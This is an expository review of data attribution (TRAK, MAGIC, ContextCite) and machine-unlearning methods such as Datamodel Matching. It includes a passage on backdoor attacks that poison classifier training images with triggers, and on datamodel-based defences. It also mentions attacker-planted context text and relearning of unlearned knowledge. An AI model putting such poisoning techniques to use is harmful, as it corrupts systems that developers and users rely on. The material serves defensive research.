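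The main obstacle to using MAGIC is that it needs a separate backward pass for each output, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single CIFAR-10 output, TRAK was 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC, but its running time hardly grows with the number of outputs. By those figures, TRAK becomes faster somewhere between 20 and 100 outputs. Chen's group, which includes Ilyas, tried to reduce MAGIC's compute by measuring combinations of outputs in one pass. With 100 passes for 500 outputs, their best method had an LDS of 0.45, about half of what MAGIC achieved with 500 passes.

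TRAK is therefore no longer the best choice for explaining a few outputs accurately. *GUILD* (2026), a paper on training agents to imitate recorded demonstrations, uses MAGIC to score the demonstrations by their effect on a single measure of performance. TRAK is still useful for finding the most influential examples for thousands of outputs at once, when the exact ranking doesn't matter.

### Attribution for image generators

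Unlike a classifier, which outputs a few numbers, an image generator outputs a whole picture, and different training images may be responsible for the background and for the animal in front of it. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) addresses this for diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image appears. The paper attributes the individual steps, rather than the finished image, to training images.

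At each step, they considered the range of final images the model could still produce, which narrows from everything it can generate to a single image. The same training image can help at one step and hinder at another. In one example, the model generated a horse over steps that count down to zero. The share of possible final images that a classifier recognised as horses rose sharply between steps 650 and 500, so the training images that mattered at those steps were the ones that helped produce the horse. Horses began to appear in the most helpful training images at about step 575. After step 500, when the horse was settled, the images with the most negative scores showed horses too.

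Georgiev and colleagues computed the scores with TRAK, using a measure of how likely the model was to generate images from the remaining range. Working on one step at a time made this practical because it avoids computing gradients through the whole generation process. They tested the scores with the LDS, using models retrained on random subsets. In a second test, they removed the highest-scoring training images for a particular generated image, retrained the model, and measured how the range of possible final images at the chosen step had changed. This test is more direct but takes more computation, because each generated image needs its own retrained models. The scores passed both tests for a small model trained on CIFAR-10 and a text-guided model trained on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

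A later MIT study by Zheng Dai and David Gifford suggests that such links weaken as the training set grows, an effect they call "attribution decay", as Gordon (2026) reports in *When AI art has no author*. They trained one model on public-domain art by 744 artists. They generated a portrait, then produced the versions that would have resulted if any one of the artists had been left out, and the portraits were extremely similar. Dai argues that if removing a piece of data doesn't change the output, it makes little sense to attribute the output to that data.

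Their method, described in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), deletes a source's influence exactly and without retraining. Different parts of the model learn from different parts of the data, so one can remove the parts that learned from that source. Gifford presents this exactness as an advantage over earlier methods, which could only approximate the effect of a deletion. But a model built this way differs from an ordinary diffusion model, and the amount of decay may differ too.

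Georgiev and colleagues removed a group of images chosen for their combined effect on one picture, while Dai and Gifford removed one source at a time, which can miss an effect that several sources share, as with the two near-identical huskies. Dai and Gifford's result is therefore strong evidence that no single artist was necessary for the portrait, but a group of similar artists could still have been necessary.

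### ContextCite

Language models also draw on text that the user supplies with a question, such as a news article. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), on which Georgiev was one of three equal first authors, traces a generated statement back to the parts of that text that caused it. As in the mT5 experiment, the text that caused a statement can differ from text that supports it. For example, if the model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, that sentence caused the claim even though nothing in the article supports it.

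ContextCite is essentially a datamodel with sentences in place of training examples. It deletes each sentence with probability one half and computes the probability p that the model would still generate the same statement. After repeating this many times, it fits a linear function to log(p / (1 − p)), with the same kind of penalty as a datamodel, and uses each sentence's coefficient as its score. This takes much less computation than fitting a datamodel to training data, because each repetition only requires running the model once on the shortened text.

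The number of deletions can be small because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, the language model Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite found the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer with 32 deletions, whereas deleting the sentences one by one would have taken 98. Removing both sentences had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model fitted well.

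The main test used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require combining several documents, and news summaries. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how much less likely the original response became when they deleted the highest-scoring sentences, and calculated the LDS for random deletions. They compared ContextCite with deleting one sentence at a time and with scores based on the model's attention weights or gradients, and concluded that ContextCite effectively identified the sentences responsible for a response. Keeping only the most relevant sentences and generating the answer again also improved results on several question-answering benchmarks, and text that an attacker had planted to control the answer consistently received high scores.

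## Removing the effect of unwanted training data

Attribution scores can show which training examples harm a model. The simplest remedy is to delete those examples and retrain, and Georgiev worked on two methods that do this. Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so he and his co-authors then looked for a way to remove the examples' effect from an already trained model.

### Finding harmful examples

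In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to a small share of the training images and gives them all the same label, such as "dog". The resulting classifier works normally except on images with the trigger, which it labels "dog". Many defences look for the altered images by searching for outliers. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argued that no search can work without further assumptions, because a trigger can look like any other feature of the data. When they pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cats without changing the labels, the resulting classifier became more likely to label anything with a hat as a cat. Some triggers occur naturally. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier trained on the unaltered data label it "tennis ball".

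They assumed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature is strong if adding one training example with it greatly raises the margin on other examples with it. They used 100,000 trained models to fit datamodels to CIFAR-10, searched for groups of images that strongly supported one another's labels, and removed the 10% of images that scored highest. In one attack, which altered 1.5% of the images, accuracy on images with the trigger was 19.9%. Retraining without the suspect images raised it to 85.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. An older defence did slightly better in six of the eight attacks, but in one of the other two it reached only 71.3%, compared with 84.7% for the new method.

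Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) looked for training examples that hurt a classifier's accuracy on the group where it performs worst. Their *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*. In one collection of faces labelled "young" or "old", young women and old men outnumbered old women and young men by four to one. D3M averages the TRAK scores for each group's validation images, gives more weight to groups with larger errors, and deletes every training image whose combined score is negative. Only the small validation set needs group labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 75.6% after D3M removed about 10,000 images. Making the groups equal in size would have required removing 30,000.

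### What unlearning should achieve

Both methods end by training a new model, which machine unlearning tries to avoid. Georgiev's main paper on the subject, written with Rinberg and colleagues, is *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024). It appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025 as *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching*. *Attribute-to-Delete* lists reasons to unlearn data, including the EU's "right to be forgotten", copyright claims, and the discovery that some of the data are toxic, outdated or poisoned.

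Unlearning starts from a model trained on all the data, and divides the data into a forget set and a retain set. The goal is a model that nobody could distinguish from an oracle model, which is one retrained from scratch on the retain set alone. Because training is partly random, the formal definition compares probabilities. For any set T of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[oracle model ∈ T] + δ

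and the same must hold with the two models swapped. The definition deliberately resembles differential privacy.

In a post about the method, Georgiev, Park and colleagues illustrated this goal with a language model that has to unlearn the Harry Potter books. Making the model perform badly on the text would be a poor solution, since it would probably lose a lot of ordinary English too. A perfectly unlearned model might even be able to recite some passages from the books, such as a sentence about making telephone calls and shouting, because many other texts contain similar sentences. Unlearning in this sense removes only what the model learned from the forget set alone, so the model should keep knowledge that the retain set also supplies.

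### The missing targets problem

Many earlier methods use gradient ascent, which changes the model's parameters to increase its error on the forget set. They usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set to preserve accuracy elsewhere. The error on each forgotten image should rise only to an oracle model's level, but gradient ascent doesn't account for that level and keeps increasing the error.

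The right level of error also differs from image to image. If a forgotten photograph has a near-duplicate in the retain set, its error should hardly change, while the error on a very unusual photograph may have to rise a lot. Training long enough to unlearn the unusual photograph therefore pushes the error on the other one too high. Georgiev and colleagues observed this problem in SCRUB, one of the best earlier methods. The model's behaviour came closest to the oracle's at different times for different images, and for many it then moved away, so no single stopping time suited them all.

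### Datamodel Matching

Georgiev and colleagues first tested an idealised method, Oracle Matching, which assumes that the oracle's outputs are available. They fine-tuned the original model to reproduce those outputs on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. Each image had its own target, and further training rarely undid the progress. A sample of about 4% of the training data was enough for the model to match the oracle on most of the retained images left out of fine-tuning.

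Nobody has the oracle's outputs without retraining, so Datamodel Matching (DMM) predicts them:

1. Before any deletion request arrives, the developer computes attribution scores. Here aᵢ(x) is the score of training example i for the model's output on image x.
2. When a request arrives, the developer takes the forget set and a random sample of the retain set, and computes a target for each image x. The target is the current output minus the scores of the forgotten examples: h(x) = f(x) − Σ aᵢ(x), where the sum runs over the forget set.
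3. The developer fine-tunes the model to reduce the squared difference between its output and the target, (f(x) − h(x))².

Suppose an image has a margin of 3.0, and the two examples in the forget set have scores of 0.8 and 0.4 for it. The target is 3.0 − 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.8, so the model's confidence in the correct label should fall from about 95% to 86%. If fine-tuning overshoots to 1.5, minimizing the squared difference raises the margin back toward 1.8, whereas gradient ascent would lower it further. If a forgotten example has a negative score, perhaps because its label was wrong, subtracting that score raises the target. The actual method sets a separate target for the model's raw score for each class, but the arithmetic is the same.

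A variant called DM-Direct stops after the second step and uses the targets as its outputs. This avoids fine-tuning, but it has to compute attribution scores for each new input, which slows the system down. The developer also has to keep the original model, which a privacy request may forbid.

### Measuring unlearning

To test these methods, Georgiev and colleagues introduced the KL divergence of margins (KLoM). They trained 100 oracle models and produced 100 unlearned ones, recorded every model's margin on an image, and sorted each group's margins into 20 bins. If P(b) is the share of oracle models in bin b and Q(b) is the share of unlearned models, the score for that image is

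KLoM = Σ P(b) · log(P(b) / Q(b))

The score is zero if the two groups have the same distribution. If the oracles are split evenly between two bins and the unlearned models are split 90 to 10, the score is about 0.51. Empty bins count as having a tiny share, which caps the score at about 12.

The strongest earlier test was U-LiRA, from Jamie Hayes and colleagues. In U-LiRA, an adversary sees a model's output on an image and guesses whether the model unlearned that image or never trained on it. Unlearning passes if the adversary is right only half the time. But a model reduced to random guessing also passes, because it treats both kinds of image alike. In one experiment, gradient ascent achieved a nearly perfect U-LiRA score, but accuracy dropped by 20%. Random guessing fails KLoM, which compares the model with oracle models that still classify most images correctly. With ten classes, a model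 that guesses at random has a margin of about −2.2 on every image, far below a good classifier's margin on most images.

This protection depends on measuring KLoM on more than the forget set. In one case, the gradient ascent settings with the best KLoM on the forget set produced a model with 10.9% accuracy, about the same as guessing. In their main comparison, Georgiev and colleagues therefore also measure KLoM on the retain set and a validation set of new images.

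### Results on image classifiers

The experiments used ResNet-9 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 classifiers on Living-17, a subset of ImageNet with 17 broad classes. For CIFAR-10, there were nine forget sets of 10 to several hundred images each. Three were random, and six contained similar images, such as dogs facing the same way. For Living-17, there was one random forget set of 500 images and two sets of 200 images, each from a single subgroup. Sets of similar images are harder to unlearn than random ones and closer to what a real request might involve.

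The table gives the range of accuracies on CIFAR-10 across the nine forget sets, using each method's best settings for the forget set.

| Method | How it works | Accuracy after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Trains a new model on the retain set | 88.3–88.5% |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the error on the forget set | 10.9–88.5% |
| Gradient descent | Continues training on the retain set | 88.4–88.5% |
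| SCRUB | Combines ascent and descent | 81.6–88.4% |
| DM-Direct | Corrects the outputs with attribution scores | 89.9–90.0% |
| DMM | Fine-tunes the model to match the corrected outputs | 89.5–89.9% |

Gradient descent preserved the model's accuracy but hardly changed its behaviour on the forget set. On KLoM scores, which the paper plots but does not list, DMM came close to full retraining on both datasets and beat all the earlier methods. Those methods often scored worse than the original model left unchanged. The comparison favoured the earlier methods, since Georgiev and colleagues tuned them separately for each forget set but kept most of DMM's settings fixed.

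Oracle Matching, which has the same fine-tuning step as DMM, took less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. Partial retraining needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set.

DMM's models did not exactly match the retrained ones. They were about one percentage point more accurate, which is harmless, and they differed most on some images in the retain set. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning reverses some of the original model's overfitting to those images.

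### Ridge regression

They also asked whether targets help when gradient descent can succeed without them. Ridge regression fits a linear model while penalising large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ridge regression has a single best solution for any dataset, so ordinary gradient descent on the retain set eventually reaches the oracle.

But it can take a long time. In their simulation, with 100 examples, 400 dimensions and five examples to forget, almost all of the necessary change was in directions that the retained examples did not cover. In those directions only the penalty moves the weights, and each step of size η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 2ηλ. Oracle Matching also trains on the forgotten examples, which do cover those directions. It was much faster at λ = 4 but slightly slower at λ = 400, where the penalty was strong enough to reduce the error quickly by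 itself.

In practice, each training step usually uses a small batch of examples. For this case, Georgiev and colleagues proved that Oracle Matching's expected squared error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps t, whereas that of gradient descent with a fixed step size shrinks no faster than 1/t². The oracle model fits all of Oracle Matching's targets exactly, so no batch moves the weights away from it. In ordinary gradient descent, different batches move the weights in different directions even at the best solution. The proof assumes the targets are the oracle's true outputs, so it supports DMM's fine-tuning step but not the predictions DMM relies on.

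### The cost and accuracy of the predictions

The compute figures leave out the work of calculating the attribution scores. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Revolutionizing Data Privacy*, a summary for business readers, describes DMM as comparable to full retraining "at a fraction of the computational cost", but this is true only of the fine-tuning. The main experiments calculated the scores using 20,000 models, each trained on half the data, which takes about as much compute as 10,000 full trainings. If every request then takes 5% of the compute of a retraining, DMM starts to save compute after about 10,500 requests.

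Georgiev and colleagues reply that this is a one-time computation, which unlearning papers usually don't count, and that scores requiring far less compute also work. DMM was still effective with 1,000 models, which lowers the break-even point to about 530 requests. TRAK took a thousandth of the compute of the full datamodels, which would lower it to about 11. The results with TRAK were worse, but still better than with earlier methods. They tested only one request at a time, which is the harder problem. As they acknowledge, the model may change so much after many requests that the developer has to compute the scores again.

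DMM also depends on the size of the attribution scores, which the LDS does not test. If the scores in the example above were ten times too small, the target would be 2.88 instead of 1.8. Even the full datamodels' scores were slightly too large, and multiplying them by about 0.9 improved the results. With more trained models, the LDS kept rising even after KLoM had almost stopped improving. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that this is because the LDS tests predictions for random halves of the data, while unlearning removes only a small set.

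Georgiev and his coauthors say one advantage of DMM is that any better attribution method should also make it better at unlearning. MAGIC is more accurate than TRAK, but it needs a separate, compute-heavy pass for each output. A 4% sample of CIFAR-10 has 2,000 images, each with one output for each of ten classes. MAGIC in its original form would therefore need 20,000 passes, which would take far more compute than the datamodels did.

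The number of outputs is also why the experiments used only classifiers with few classes. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 outputs at every position in a text. Georgiev and colleagues say that extending DMM directly to such models would take too much computation and would need additional techniques.

### What remains in the weights

The formal definition of unlearning covers the whole model, but DMM and KLoM deal only with its outputs. Two models can give the same outputs and still differ in what their parameters contain. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference matters, citing Georgiev and colleagues' paper for the idea of an oracle model.

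They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and an oracle on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages were almost identical to the oracle's. When they trained both models on Korean, the fine-tuned one learned it much faster. The same happened with a model that had to unlearn multiplication and division. But when they trained a new, randomly initialised model to match the oracle, it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The fine-tuned model's advantage therefore came from its old parameters.

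This is strong evidence against relying on output matching when an attacker can fine-tune the model, as anyone can with open weights. Better attribution would not help, because Lee and colleagues used the oracle's real outputs. Their test was more demanding than Georgiev's in one respect, since Korean made up half of the training data, while the CIFAR-10 forget sets were at most about 2% of the training data. It is still unclear how much information about a few hundred images remains after DMM.

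To make relearning harder, Lee and colleagues add noise to the unlearned model's parameters and then train the damaged model to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as a fully retrained one, but the method took 60–80% as much compute as full retraining. Adding such a step to DMM would use up most of the compute that DMM saves.

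Yang and Yeung (2026) raised a different objection to oracle comparisons in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*. They taught language models invented facts, had them unlearn some, and compared them with retrained models. Methods that matched the retrained model on the prompts used for unlearning could still leave related knowledge in place. On held-out forgotten facts, models that passed the usual test had an error 2.82 nats lower than if they had never learned those facts, equivalent to about 17 times the probability. DMM is less exposed to this problem because Georgiev and colleagues also measured KLoM on new images. However, an average over all new images could hide a failure on the few that closely resemble the forget set.

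### Language models and verification

Other researchers have also used attribution in unlearning for language models. *GUARD* (2025) uses it to guide both what a model unlearns and what it retains. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes attribution the training objective, so that an attribution method no longer traces the model's answers to the forgotten data. One version relies on watermarks, special characters hidden in each data owner's texts, and measures how strongly the model would produce an owner's watermark after an answer. In tests on Llama 2 with a benchmark of fictitious authors, several attribution methods worked about equally well. Training against attribution avoids predicting every output of a retrained model, but gives up DMM's explicit target. An answer that the retain set fully supports might still need to stay the same.

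If a company uses attribution to honour deletion requests, the people who make the requests can't easily check its scores, because calculating them takes so much compute. Neel, one of Georgiev's co-authors on DMM, worked on this problem with Ari Karchmer and Martin Pawelczyk in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025). Their protocol is an exchange between a powerful "prover", which computes the scores, and a "verifier" with little compute. If both follow the protocol, then with probability 1 − δ the verifier accepts scores whose mean squared error is within ε of the best possible. If the prover cheats, the verifier either detects it or still gets good scores, except with probability δ.

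The verifier has to retrain a number of models proportional to 1/ε², so halving the permitted error quadruples the number of retraining runs. A larger dataset does not require more runs, though each run takes longer. Because the guarantee concerns squared error, it covers the size of the scores, which DMM needs to be accurate. The guarantee applies only to average error, so the prediction for a particular forget set could still be poor. It also covers only the scores, so a company could pass the check and then fail to fine-tune its model properly.
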